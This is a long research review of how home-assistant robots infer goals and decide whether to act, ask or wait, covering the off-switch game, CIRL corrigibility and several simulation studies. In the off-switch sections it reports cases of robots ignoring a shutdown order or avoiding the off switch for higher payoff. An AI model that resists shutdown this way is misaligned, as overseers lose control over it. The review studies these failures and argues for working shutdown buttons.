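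For a restricted kind of help, it is possible to guarantee a limit on how many wrong offers an assistant makes. In one example, an assistant opens doors for someone walking through a building. The person can manage alone, always accepts a useful offer, and loses nothing if the assistant opens the wrong door. The assistant sets aside the goals that the person's actions have ruled out and makes the offer most likely to suit those that remain. Each rejected offer at least halves the total starting probability of the remaining goals. If the true goal started at one in eight, the assistant makes at most three wrong offers.

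Averaged over all goals, the number of wrong offers is at most the entropy of the starting probabilities, a standard measure of uncertainty:

H = −Σ P(g) × log₂ P(g)

With probabilities of 0.48, 0.36 and 0.16, H is about 1.46, so the assistant would make at most one or two wrong offers on average. But this guarantee applies only when a wrong action carries no penalty. With c = 0, the threshold c / (b + c) is zero, and the assistant should always offer something. The model doesn't include the option of doing nothing. The guarantee therefore can't be used to work out how often a robot should hold back from squeezing lemons.

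In Fern and colleagues' model, the person behaves according to a fixed pattern, which the assistant uses to interpret their actions. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (CIRL, 2016) instead treats the person as a second player. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues describe CIRL as a game in which only the person knows the details of the reward function, the formula that scores each outcome. The robot has to learn those details during the game. When Malik and colleagues solved larger versions of the game, the person's best strategy included teaching, and the robot did better by interpreting the person's actions as lessons.

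Doing nothing for a turn is more useful when the person can use that turn to show what they want. Someone who wants lemonade, for example, might put the lemons on the counter where the robot can see them. But the robot has to interpret the gesture correctly, and *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that the right conclusion depends on the person's whole strategy, including what they would have done with a different goal. If the person was only clearing space on a shelf, the robot may wrongly conclude that they want lemonade.

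CIRL also requires a complete list of possible goals before the interaction starts, and assumes that the person's goal stays fixed. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025), the current version of their paper on open-universe assistance games, replaces the single goal with a set that can grow, shrink and change. The paper describes exact calculation as impossible in such a game and offers GOOD as an approximation. It doesn't claim that GOOD finds the best action or settles on the right goals.

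In their game, the robot's reward is the number of the person's current goals it has satisfied, so an unwanted action doesn't lower the reward unless it interferes with one of those goals. Slicing the loaf counts as harm only if "keep the loaf whole" is one of them, and people rarely think to mention such wishes. The reward function therefore gives the robot little reason to hold back, and GOOD's caution comes almost entirely from its thresholds and prompts.

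### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses an assistance game to study whether a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot is considering one action, which is worth U to the person. It knows roughly how likely different values of U are, but only the person knows the true value. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

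A rational person allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Proposing therefore keeps the good outcomes and replaces the bad ones with zero. Suppose the action is squeezing lemons, worth +2 or −3, and the robot is 90% sure that the person wants lemonade. Acting immediately is worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5, and proposing is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the difference the robot's incentive to defer:

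Δ = value of proposing − the larger of (value of acting, 0)

Here Δ is 0.3. Δ is provably never negative if the person is rational, and provably above zero whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. It shrinks as the robot becomes more certain, to 0.03 at 99% confidence.

The argument supports checking with the person more than it supports doing nothing. At 48% confidence, squeezing lemons without asking has an expected value of −0.6, compared with 0 for doing nothing and 0.96 for proposing it first. Doing nothing never has a higher expected value than proposing in this game, because the person judges perfectly and asking carries no penalty.

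Without those two assumptions, the robot has less reason to defer. If the person gives the wrong answer one time in five, proposing is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 3 = 1.38 at 90% confidence, so acting immediately is better. At 48% confidence, proposing is still worth about 0.46, which is better than acting immediately or doing nothing. A less confident robot can therefore benefit from an adviser who is too unreliable to help a more confident one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a toddler riding alone in a self-driving car. The car's goal is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a large off switch.

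*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result in a model where the person first communicates a preference. If the person makes errors, the robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about what they want. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Extra uncertainty makes it defer more and accomplish less. The loss is larger when it has more actions to choose from, and a household robot may have hundreds.

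If asking a question carries a penalty k, the robot should propose an action only if Δ is greater than k. So if the penalty is more than 0.3, a robot that is 90% confident should squeeze the lemons without checking. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) describes the opposite extreme, a robot that asks whether to shut off before it picks up each mug or rinses each plate. It would almost never do anything unwanted, but it would be too annoying to use.

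Freedman and Gleave also show that the option to stay idle can give a robot a reason to ignore an order to shut off. In their example, the game lasts 100 rounds, action A is worth −1 and action B is worth +1. The robot proposes A in the first round, and the person tells it to shut off. The robot can infer that A is bad, but B might still be valuable in the remaining 99 rounds. Its best strategy is to ignore the order, stay idle for the rest of that round, and propose B in the next. Adding a third answer, "wait", solves the problem if the person is rational, because they would then say "shut off" only when the robot has nothing useful left to do. Someone who shouts "stop" in a real kitchen may not make that distinction, which is a good reason for the emergency stop to bypass the planner.

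### When the robot knows something the person doesn't

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, remove that assumption. In their main example, a person wants an assistant program to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether its code is the legacy or the modern kind. All four combinations are equally likely, and the payoff for running the code is:

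| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks for permission but can't say which kind of code it has, the person refuses on version 1.0, where the code is worth −1 on average, and agrees on version 2.0, where it is worth +2 on average. The overall average payoff is 1. If the assistant runs legacy code immediately and asks only about modern code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. Not asking about legacy code is therefore better here, even though the person is rational and asking carries no penalty.

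Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything the other knows, that side can safely make every decision. When neither side does, giving the person more information can, surprisingly, leave them with fewer chances to say no. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant should always ask when the person knows only the first digit of the version number. When the person knows the full number, the assistant should run one kind of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33.

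Letting the assistant send more messages can also make it defer less, unless it can report everything it has observed. An assistant that can report everything can always leave the decision to the person. This is a reason for a household robot to include what it has seen in its questions. If the robot sees that the milk is a week out of date but asks only "Shall I pour the milk?", the person has to decide without knowing the milk is old.

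The payoff of 1.75 is better only if the payoffs capture everything that matters to the person. Garber and colleagues warn that a payoff function may leave out some of what people want, in which case an AI that avoids the off switch to earn a higher payoff could harm them.

### When the true goal is missing from the list

The robot has reason to defer only if its beliefs include the possibility that it is wrong. Suppose it lists only lemonade and iced tea as possible goals, but the person wants the window open. Fetching a glass suits both listed goals, so the robot calculates that doing so can't be a mistake. Δ is then zero, and if asking carries any penalty, the robot should fetch the glass without checking. Adding an unspecified goal with 16% probability raises Δ only to 0.08, which is the value of asking "Would you like a drink?".

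The guarantee for harmless offers has the same problem. The number of wrong offers is at most −log₂ of the probability that the assistant initially assigned to the true goal. This limit is ten if the probability was one in 1,024, but there is no limit if it was zero.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, propose a way for a robot to detect that none of its hypotheses fits. Robots often assume that people choose movements with a probability proportional to

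exp(−β × cost)

The cost is how badly the movement serves the person's goal under a given hypothesis, and β is how closely the person's behaviour is expected to follow that hypothesis. If one movement has a cost of 1 and another has a cost of 3, β = 1 makes the lower-cost one about seven times as likely, and β = 0 makes them equally likely. Earlier methods fixed β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues' robot estimates it together with the goal. If the person keeps making movements that have a high cost under every hypothesis, low values of β fit best, which suggests that the robot's list of hypotheses is incomplete.

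Twelve people guided a robot arm holding a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. When people steered around the laptop and the robot's list included distance from the laptop, the method identified the right goal with high confidence. In another example, a person pushed the arm to keep the cup upright, which wasn't on the list. With β fixed, the robot interpreted the pushes as a preference about distance from the table, and its movements began to oscillate. With β estimated, it mostly ignored the pushes and moved smoothly. Like taking no action, estimating β limited the damage from the missing goal but couldn't teach the robot to keep the cup upright.

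Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that detection becomes harder as the list becomes richer, because some hypothesis will explain almost any single action. They suggest collecting much more input from the person, until no hypothesis explains all of it. GOOD's list is about as rich as possible, because its goals can be any sentence a language model can write. However, the first version of GOOD is poorly suited to this remedy because it resets the probabilities in every round.

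A robot can also list the right goals but score them wrongly. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) gives an example in which a programmer may have typed a plus sign instead of a minus. An action is worth 2 to half of people and −50 to the other half. One robot in ten has the faulty formula, which values the action at 2 for the first half and 54 for the second. A faulty robot therefore expects the action to be good whatever the person says, and has no reason to obey an order to shut down. In 5% of cases, a faulty robot is paired with a person the action harms, and the loss of 50 in those cases lowers the average by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the average result is negative whatever the person does.

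If the programmers instead hard-code the robot to stop when told, the person can always avoid the loss, and the average result rises to 0.9. The stop works because it doesn't depend on the robot's estimate of what the person wants. This protection fails if the robot can choose a route on which nobody can stop it. Carey concludes that the theorems about deferring, which assume that the robot's belief is correct, can't replace a working shutdown button.

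*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends the idea by ranking safety objectives above the task. The robot first rules out options that violate a safety objective, then compares the rest on the task, so no expected gain from the task can outweigh an order to stop. A no-action rule offers less protection, even when software enforces it, because it depends on the robot detecting its own uncertainty, and Carey's faulty robot would pass any confidence threshold.

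### Unknown costs and the cost of waiting

The threshold c / (b + c) requires numbers that nobody has measured for most household actions. If squeezing lemons gains 2 when it is right and loses between 1 and 6 when it is wrong, the threshold could be anywhere from 33% to 75%. A robot that is 48% sure that squeezing lemons is right can't determine from this range whether to act.

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) avoids estimating how harmful each kind of error is. It limits how often a program may decline to answer, then makes the program as accurate as possible within those limits. A household robot could follow a similar rule and stay idle on at most, for example, 10% of turns. But this quota would force the robot to guess on an afternoon when more turns than that were confusing. It also wouldn't make the robot more cautious with a glass, which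 can break, than with a loaf of bread.

Errors in the probabilities also cause problems. According to the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), Chow's rule isn't appropriate when a program has to estimate its confidence from data, as a robot planner must. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* proposes a separate threshold for each class of answer and reports better results than Chow's rule on remote-sensing images. A robot could similarly have a separate threshold for each kind of action, adjusted according to how often that action turned out to be wrong. Designers who don't know the exact costs could do this roughly by setting a low threshold for Open and a high one for Break.

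Finally, doing nothing can itself be harmful. If it loses d, acting is better when p × b − (1 − p) × c > −d, which gives

p > (c − d) / (b + c)

With b = 2, c = 3 and d = 1, the threshold for squeezing lemons falls from 60% to 40%. For a robot that is 48% sure, squeezing them is then better than standing still, but fetching a glass is still better than both.

Once d is at least as large as c, the threshold drops to zero or below, and the robot should act on any guess. Suppose a pan is smoking on the stove and the robot doesn't know whether the cook intends it. Turning off the ring by mistake loses 1, because the cook has to light it again, while leaving a dangerous pan alone might lose 20 on average. The robot should turn off the ring even if it thinks the cook probably wants it on. If the pan is only warm, d is small and waiting is sensible. As the pan heats up, d grows, and at some point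 the robot should act even if it has learned nothing new about what the cook wants. A rule based only on how the goals rank can't identify that point.

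## Simulation experiments on tracking goals and acting on guesses

Decision theory gives the confidence a planner needs before it acts, but it can't predict how often the planner will guess a person's goal correctly or what will happen after a wrong guess. Researchers have mostly studied those questions in simulation, where a program plays the person. They therefore know the true goal and can repeat the same scenario hundreds of times without causing real damage.

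### GOOD with simulated shoppers and householders

Ma and colleagues tested the first version of GOOD on ten shopping profiles and five household profiles. Five of the shoppers wanted a chocolate cake, most with a complication such as a gluten allergy or trouble choosing between flavours. The household robot's tasks included gathering ingredients for a breakfast sandwich and moving valuables into a safe.

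The team compared GOOD with two simpler planners. The "No Goals" planner keeps no list of goals and works from the whole conversation. The "No Inference" planner keeps the list, but a language model picks the most likely goal directly, without calculating probabilities. In the first paper, a language model graded the results, and GOOD scored higher than both planners on shopping and household tasks.

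The results in Ma's thesis are more mixed. It adds human raters, who made 13 evaluations in one setting and 19 in the other. They rated GOOD clearly above the No Inference planner, but not significantly above the No Goals planner in either setting. For the household robot, the model grader's scores for GOOD were not significantly higher than those for the No Goals planner either.

So few human ratings could easily fail to show a modest improvement. The model's gradings are also less informative than the same number of separate runs would be, because the team ran each profile once and had the model grade each run 20 times. Repeated grading averages out the grader's inconsistency but not chance differences between runs. Poor goals don't seem to explain the lack of improvement, since the model grader gave GOOD's goal lists average scores of 96% to 97% for being reasonable. A planner may not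 need a separate list of goals when it can read the whole of a short conversation.

None of this shows whether taking no action helped. The grading prompt for the robot's actions included the instruction "Ignore the no actions" and another not to penalise inefficiency, so a robot earned no direct credit for waiting until it understood the request and lost nothing for wasting ten rounds. A proper test would run GOOD twice on the same profiles, once with the no-action rule and once with the robot forced to choose an action, and count the unwanted actions. No reported comparison removes the rule in this way.

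### GOOD's 2026 results

For the May 2026 version, Ma and colleagues used ten shoppers, ten householders and two sets of programming tasks. The main baseline was a "full context" planner, which reads the whole conversation but doesn't keep a list of goals. Every planner could choose "no action" or ask a question, so these tests don't isolate the effect of the no-action option either.

In each domain, at least one configuration of GOOD matched or beat the other methods on the task itself. But the team tried seven combinations of models and settings for GOOD and only one for each other method, so GOOD's best result was more likely to benefit from chance. The team also chose the 0.85 win-rate threshold after comparing several values on a single shopper.

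In a smaller comparison, participants recruited through the website Prolific rated the final shopping baskets and, for four of the householders, the robot's actions. The planners in these runs used the older GPT-4.1-mini.

| Planner | Shopping, human raters | Shopping, model grader | Robot, human raters | Robot, model grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | 65% | 76% | 44% | 29% |
| GOOD with pairwise comparisons | 75% | 82% | 63% | 76% |
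| GOOD with one likeliest goal | 77% | 84% | 62% | 48% |

Unlike the thesis's raters, these people preferred GOOD to a planner given the whole conversation, by 10 to 12 points for shopping and 18 to 20 points in the home. They saw almost no difference between the two versions of GOOD, even though only one calculates win rates and applies thresholds. The benefit may therefore come from writing down candidate goals rather than measuring uncertainty about them.

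GOOD's advantage may also come from longer conversations. It usually took more rounds than the full-context planner, and human raters scored its conversations with the householders at 87% to 89%, compared with 67% for the full-context planner's. Making the full-context planner ask as many questions as GOOD would help separate the two explanations.

Ma and colleagues report correlations between human and model scores of 0.99 on the shopping tasks and 0.85 on the robot tasks, which they take as support for using model graders elsewhere. Each correlation can be reproduced from just three pairs of average scores, and three points can line up by chance. On the robot tasks, the model's scores for the two versions of GOOD differed by 28 points, while people's scores differed by less than two.

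The main shopping tests also graded baskets in a way that favours acting. The grader scored each part of the basket out of 10 and combined the parts as

score = 0.4 × required items + 0.2 × useful items + 0.1 × extras + 0.3 × absence of forbidden items

One forbidden item cuts the last part of the score from 10 to 3, and two or more cut it to 0. Zoe, one of the simulated shoppers, is allergic to nuts. A basket with everything she needs for her lemon cake plus a bag of peanuts scores 4 + 2 + 1 + 0.9 = 7.9, which rounds to 8. An empty basket scores 3. A planner that guesses and buys an allergen can therefore score much higher than one that buys nothing.

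### BALI: scoring actions against several goals

GOOD infers goals only from what people say, although their actions are often just as informative. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) present BALI, a cooking assistant that uses both. The person states a loose preference, such as "something sweet and healthy", and then takes turns acting with the robot.

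After each of the person's actions, a language model updates a list of plausible dishes. Another model scores how strongly each dish, and each stated preference, "pulls" the robot towards each available action. The total for an action a is

S(a) = Σ w_g × F_g(a) + Σ w_l × F_l(a)

F_g(a) is the pull of dish g toward action a, and F_l(a) is the pull of preference l. The weights w_g and w_l set how much each one counts. Suppose the plausible dishes are fruit oatmeal and a fruit parfait, the person has asked for something sweet, and all weights are 1. If cutting fruit gets 4 from each dish and 3 from "sweet", its total is 11. If boiling water gets 5 from the oatmeal and nothing else, its total is 5. The robot cuts the fruit, which is useful whichever dish the person wants.

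BALI also looks ahead. It adds up the scores over possible sequences of human and robot actions, takes the first action in the sequence with the highest total, and then plans again.

This resembles the expected-value calculation in decision theory, except that a possible goal can never lower an action's score. Pouring oil into a bowl could gain points for helping with a stir-fry and would lose none for ruining a fruit salad. BALI must also choose an action on every turn, even after asking a question, because its list of actions has no idle option.

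### When BALI asks a question

BALI measures its uncertainty with entropy, H, the same quantity that limits the number of wrong offers in Fern and colleagues' door-opening example. It asks a question when

H > C(t) × log(n)

Here n is the number of plausible goals, and C(t) is the penalty for interrupting at time t. The penalty is highest just after a question and then falls linearly to a minimum, which discourages the robot from asking again immediately. Since entropy can't exceed log(n), the rule effectively compares the penalty with the robot's uncertainty as a fraction of its maximum.

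That share is 92% for the earlier belief of 48% lemonade, 36% iced tea and 16% anything else. If the cost starts at 1 after a question and falls by 0.1 per step, the robot would ask again after one step, when the cost reaches 0.9. With probabilities of 85%, 10% and 5%, the share is 47%, and the robot would wait six steps.

BALI chooses the question by generating possible answers and estimating how much each would reduce its uncertainty. "Warm or chilled?" is a good question when the candidates are oatmeal and a parfait, because either answer rules one out. For simplicity, the method treats all answers as equally likely.

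The rule for asking questions weighs the interruption against all of the robot's current uncertainty, including any part that the best available question wouldn't resolve. This is cruder than the description in the paper's abstract, according to which the robot asks only when the expected information outweighs the interruption. The rule also ignores the stakes, so a robot that is equally unsure about a garnish and about an ingredient that could ruin the meal is equally likely to ask about either.

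### 967 simulated meals

Ghose and colleagues tested BALI on 30 recipes, from pasta to parfaits, without giving the robot the list. The recipes averaged about 23 steps. They paired preferences such as "sweet" and "breakfast" wherever at least one recipe satisfied both, which produced 967 runs. In each run, a simulated cook followed one matching recipe perfectly, so any extra step counted as the robot's mistake.

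| Planner | Mistakes per run | True goal ranked first (top-1) | True goal in the first three (top-3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD baseline | 13.44 | 56.7% | 89.8% |
| Small language model alone | 13.09 | 56.4% | 87.3% |
| Observed actions alone | 11.75 | 49.8% | 87.3% |
| Large language model alone | 11.40 | 45.4% | 74.9% |
| BALI without questions | 4.90 | 57.5% | 98.1% |
| BALI with questions, small model | 4.10 | 75.2% | 98.8% |
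| BALI with questions, large model | 3.12 | 78.9% | 98.9% |

The GOOD baseline and BALI without questions ranked the true goal first about equally often, but BALI made only slightly more than a third as many mistakes, so better top guesses can't explain the difference. The baseline chose each action to serve only its top-ranked goal, which was wrong 43% of the time. BALI chose actions that suited several goals, and the true goal was among its top three 98% of the time.

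The comparison still doesn't show how much the extra goals contributed, because BALI also looks ahead and considers what the cook has done. It also isn't a fair test of the published GOOD, which can serve several goals at once or take no action, whereas this baseline had to act on its single most likely goal. The 13.44 mistakes are therefore better evidence against acting that way than against GOOD.

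Asking questions helped, but the drop from 4.90 mistakes to 3.12 appears to combine the effects of adding questions and switching to a larger model. BALI asked an average of 1.94 questions per run. If the version without questions used the small model, asking them prevented 0.8 mistakes, or about 0.4 per question. On that estimate, a question is worthwhile only if being interrupted bothers the cook less than 40% as much as an unwanted step.

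Ghose and colleagues report that BALI with questions made its last wrong guess within the first 7% of a run. That would put the true goal first at least 93% of the time, but they report 75% to 79%. The timing figure needs explaining before anyone relies on it.

A separate test gave the robot the full list of 30 recipes. The GOOD baseline's mistakes fell from 13.44 to 4.98, even though it ranked the true goal first less often, at 49%. BALI's fell to 1.92 without questions and 1.64 with them. When the robot also had thousands of example sequences for every recipe, it averaged 0.12 mistakes, and none when it could ask questions. A complete list of possible goals evidently helps, but no designer can supply one for a real home.

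The team also tried BALI on a real robot arm, in three trials with members of their research group who hadn't worked on the project. Coloured beads stood in for liquids, and the blender had no blades. One participant asked for "something quick" and began a smoothie, but the robot started blending while there were still ingredients to fetch. Another wanted a salad, and the robot asked whether they would use the pan or the bowl. The answer made the goal clear, but the participant marked one later step, pouring oil into the bowl, as a mistake.

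The robot needed 12 to 14 seconds of computation at each step, even with the small model and a plan only two steps deep. A person could finish several steps of the recipe in that time. Over a 23-step recipe with the robot taking half the turns, the waiting adds up to more than two minutes.

### Averaging over goals or committing to one

*Proactive Assistance Agent with Online Goal Recognition* (Shen, Hu and Zhang, 2026) reports a cleaner test of acting on several goals, without a language model. A simulated person, called the actor, walks through a grid of rooms, collecting coloured keys to open matching doors. A helper can also fetch keys and open doors, but doesn't know which of two to six possible destinations is the actor's goal.

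In one example, the actor would need 17 steps to fetch the blue key, open the blue door and reach the red goal without help. As the actor walks towards the key, the probability the helper assigns to the red goal rises from 50% to about 80%. The helper opens the door first, and the actor reaches the goal in 11 steps.

The helper values each task by the number of steps it would save the actor, averaged over the possible goals. Shen and colleagues compared this helper with two others that treat all goals as equally likely until they commit to one, and then never switch. One commits after six of the actor's moves, and the other commits when its belief in a goal passes a threshold. A "uniform" helper calculates savings in the same way but always treats every goal as equally likely.

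Across 500 layouts, the actor needed an average of about 40 steps when working alone. The helper that averaged using an updated belief saved 13.7 steps, the threshold helper 12.0, the uniform helper 10.1 and the six-move helper 9.9. A helper that took the nearest key to the nearest door saved 4.1. With only two possible goals, the threshold helper did as well as the averaging helper, and it saved at least some steps in 77% of layouts, compared with 70% for the averaging helper. With more goals, the threshold helper was easier to mislead, for example when the actor's route to one destination passed close to another.

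The threshold in this experiment was only five percentage points above an equal split, so with six goals the helper committed at about 22% confidence. The results are therefore a good argument against committing early and permanently, but they don't show how a robot that waits for 80% or 90% confidence would do.

Shen and colleagues also made the actor move at random part of the time. When half its decisions were random, the actor needed 144 steps alone, 76 with the averaging helper and 78 with the uniform one. Inferring the goal added little because the actor's movements revealed little about it. The threshold helper did worse than the uniform one at most noise levels. It beat averaging at 40% noise, with 64 steps against 65, but the actor had needed 69 steps with the threshold helper when it was less erratic, so that result may be a fluke.

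This helper also rarely has a reason to do nothing. If a task would save no steps under a goal, the software looks for a later task that would and credits the first task with that saving. If it finds none, it drops the first task for that goal. The software never subtracts harm from the total. Even the averaging helper saved no steps in 35% of layouts, and the calculation doesn't include whether standing still would have been better there.

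### When the simulated person can put things back

The actor in the grid takes a new route when a door opens, but unlike people at home, it never undoes the helper's work. If a robot puts the cereal bowl in the sink just before breakfast, somebody has to take it out again.

Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, study a robot that receives no requests. It watches where a person moves objects each day and tries to move them before the person does. Researchers have often tested such robots offline, by replaying a fixed record of someone's day and comparing the robot's choices with it. If the robot puts a bowl in the wrong place, the record continues as though the bowl were still in the cupboard. In a closed-loop evaluation, the simulated person reacts to what the robot does, and the robot has to handle the results of its actions.

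Patel and Chernova's test covers three simulated households over several weeks. The language model gpt-4o-mini plays the person, using a record of the day so far and the person's planned moves for the next two hours. When the robot makes a move that doesn't match the plan, the model chooses whether to leave the object there, put it back, or carry it to where the person will need it. For comparison, a scripted user fetches each object from wherever the robot left it but never puts anything back just to correct the robot.

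The main measure is

net actions saved = (moves the person could skip − extra moves to undo the robot's work) / moves the person would have made alone

One example day in the paper has 68 moves. If the robot spared the person 20 of them and caused 8 extra, the score would be 12 / 68, or about 18%.

| Planner | Scripted user | Reacting user |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gpt-4o-mini | +19.5% | −174.5% |
| STREAK | +20.3% | −159.9% |
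| SLaTe-PRO | +16.6% | +2.1% |
| GAP | +30.8% | +17.7% |
| Oracle, which knows the person's next moves | +51.3% | +44.4% |

SLaTe-PRO and STREAK are earlier methods that learn to predict the person's next moves. GAP is Patel and Chernova's own method. With the reacting user, the plain language model increased the moves in a day from 68 to about 187. The scripted user never undoes anything, so net actions saved can't fall below zero and this problem didn't show up. It didn't show up in offline testing either. STREAK's accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.68 offline and 0.002 with the reacting user.

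The plain planner used a small model from 2024, so its score doesn't show how a current model would do. But GAP used the same model to label the person's activities, so a better language model doesn't explain GAP's advantage. How the plain planner used the model probably mattered. At every time step, it prompted the model for up to ten moves to make "RIGHT NOW". The instructions were to list only helpful moves, and an empty list was a valid answer, but the prompt had no explicit option to do nothing and no instruction to avoid a move that the person had just reversed.

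### Why errors compound

A wrong move leaves the home in a state that the robot has rarely seen, such as a cereal bowl on the sofa. Its next prediction is then less reliable, which makes another wrong move more likely. When the robot retrains on the household's recent history, it also trains on its own mistakes.

Patel and Chernova describe this with a simple model. The robot starts with an error rate of ε₀, and each error raises the rate by k. It reaches 100% after

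(1 − ε₀) / k

errors. If the robot starts at 10% and each error adds one percentage point, 90 errors are enough. The first error takes ten steps on average, but later ones come faster and faster, and the robot reaches the 90th after about 235 steps. From then on, every action is wrong.

The model overestimates errors for a robot that can recover, because nothing in it lowers the error rate. In the simulations, a person who put the bowl back returned the home to a more familiar state, and GAP stayed useful despite making many mistakes. But the model does show that doing nothing instead of making a doubtful move keeps later predictions more reliable, as well as preventing a mistake now. A calculation that covers only a single decision misses this effect on later predictions.

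### How GAP decides to hold back

GAP uses a language model to sort the person's past moves into activities, such as "cereal or oatmeal breakfast". For each activity, it learns which objects the person usually moves and in what order. During the day, it tracks which activities are probably under way and predicts the next ones. It then proposes moves that would help with the current or predicted activities, and does nothing if no proposal passes its checks.

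A proposed move must first pass a confidence threshold of 0.1. This is low, because if a correct move saves the person one action and a wrong one adds one, a move needs a 50% chance of being correct to break even. But GAP also checks whether the necessary earlier steps are complete, whether the time is right and whether the person has accepted similar help before. With the reacting user, 62% of its moves for a current activity and 53% of those for a future one saved the person an action, so a confidence of 0.1 evidently doesn't mean a 10% chance that the move will help.

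Patel and Chernova chose a threshold of 0.1 because it saved the most actions in their simulations. A higher threshold would make the robot more conservative. The best setting for a real household could be quite different, especially if some mistakes are worse than others.

GAP learns separately for each combination of object and place whether the person accepts it. If the person repeatedly takes the bowl out of the sink, the robot becomes less likely to put it there. It also briefly avoids repeating a move the person has just reversed. The robot can stop without working out why the person objected. Old evidence gradually counts for less, so the robot may eventually try again.

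The robot also learns how early to act. It starts by moving objects up to 30 minutes before it expects the person to need them, then extends this window after successes and shortens it after failures. The increases and decreases cancel out when one move in three fails. That can still save work overall, but the person may dislike having to correct a third of the robot's moves.

Rejected moves are also useful training data, because the robot has to learn from the home as it is, including the effects of its own mistakes. When Patel and Chernova removed these moves from the records used for retraining, the robot's net actions saved fell by 14.3 percentage points with the scripted user, and the share of the person's moves that the robot disrupted rose by 19.1 points.

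### What simulated people can and cannot show

Simulation can expose a flaw when researchers change one thing and keep the rest the same. Patel and Chernova ran the same planners in the same households and changed only how the person responded. The plain model was helpful with a scripted user but worse than useless with one who reacted. It also beat SLaTe-PRO with the scripted user and lost badly to it with the reacting one, so any ranking from a test in which the person never reacts is suspect.

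But the size of the effect depends on how the simulated person behaves. The −174.5% reflects how often gpt-4o-mini chose to put objects back after reading a particular prompt with five worked examples. Real people might tolerate a mug in the wrong place, or they might unplug the robot. The simulated person can't unplug it, or use the time it saves for new activities. Patel and Chernova acknowledge that their test leaves out such new activities, such as making an omelette because the robot has taken over the toast.

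The other simulated people are also unusually easy for a planner to deal with. BALI's cook never makes a mistake or changes the menu. The actor in the grid follows an optimal plan, with random moves that poorly represent human habits, distractions and second thoughts. Nearly all of the profiles for GOOD's 2026 shoppers and householders include the line "You also like casual conversation", and the prompt tells the simulated person not to reveal their preferences too quickly. A planner that asks many questions will do well with people who enjoy questions and reveal their preferences gradually. These tests can't show when a real person would find the robot tiresome.

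These experiments also provide little evidence about harm from inaction. When the helper in the grid or GAP's robot stands still, the person does the work alone at the usual pace. BALI can't stand still, and GOOD's grading gives an empty basket a low score, whatever the reason. None of the experiments includes a pan that gets hotter while the robot waits for a clearer instruction. A simulator could include one easily and safely, and could count both the meals the robot ruined by turning off the stove and the fires it allowed by leaving it on.

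## Tests of whether the goal probabilities can be trusted

A planner is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that goals it puts at 90% turn out to be correct nine times in ten. A rule such as "slice the loaf only above 90%" is useful only if the planner is well calibrated. The simulations give some reason to doubt this. Patel and Chernova's robot would make a move at a confidence of 0.1, yet more than half of its moves saved the person work.

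Two planners can be equally accurate but differ in calibration. Suppose each predicts in 100 cases that a person wants a loaf sliced and is right in 80 of them, but one always reports 80% confidence and the other 99%. If a wanted slice gains 1 point and an unwanted one loses 9, slicing is worthwhile only above 90% confidence. The first planner therefore leaves every loaf alone, while the second slices them all, gaining 80 points and losing 180.

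### Getting a probability out of a language model

A planner can get a measure of confidence from a language model in several ways.

| Method | What the software uses | Access it needs | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The probability of each word or option letter | The model's token probabilities | Length of the text, preference for certain letters |
| Stated confidence | A number the model writes | Text only | Overconfidence, wording of the prompt |
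| Agreement among samples | How often repeated answers match | Text only, but several runs | The same mistake in every run |
| Pairwise comparison | The model's choices between two goals | Text only | Order of the two goals, choice of rivals |

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that token probabilities are the only probabilities a language model produces without special prompting. Multiplying them gives a probability for a whole answer, but each extra token lowers the product. If "fetch water" has two tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, its probability is 0.25. If "fetch the bottle of water" has five tokens at 0.7 each, its probability is only 0.17, even though each of its tokens is more likely. A common correction for an answer of T tokens is to take the T-th root of the product, which gives 0.5 and 0.7. These corrected scores don't add up to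 one over all possible answers, so they aren't probabilities.

The first version of GOOD avoids this problem because it scores the same sentence under every goal. But small errors still compound. If the model makes each token 10% too likely under one goal, that goal's score for a 20-token sentence will be almost seven times too high.

A planner can ask any chatbot to state its confidence, but the number may carry little information. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. If a robot relied on such a model, the stated confidence would pass almost any threshold. Larger models may do better, but researchers disagree about whether stated confidence or token probability is more reliable. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026)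 shows that the result can depend on how the two are compared, even when the answers stay the same.

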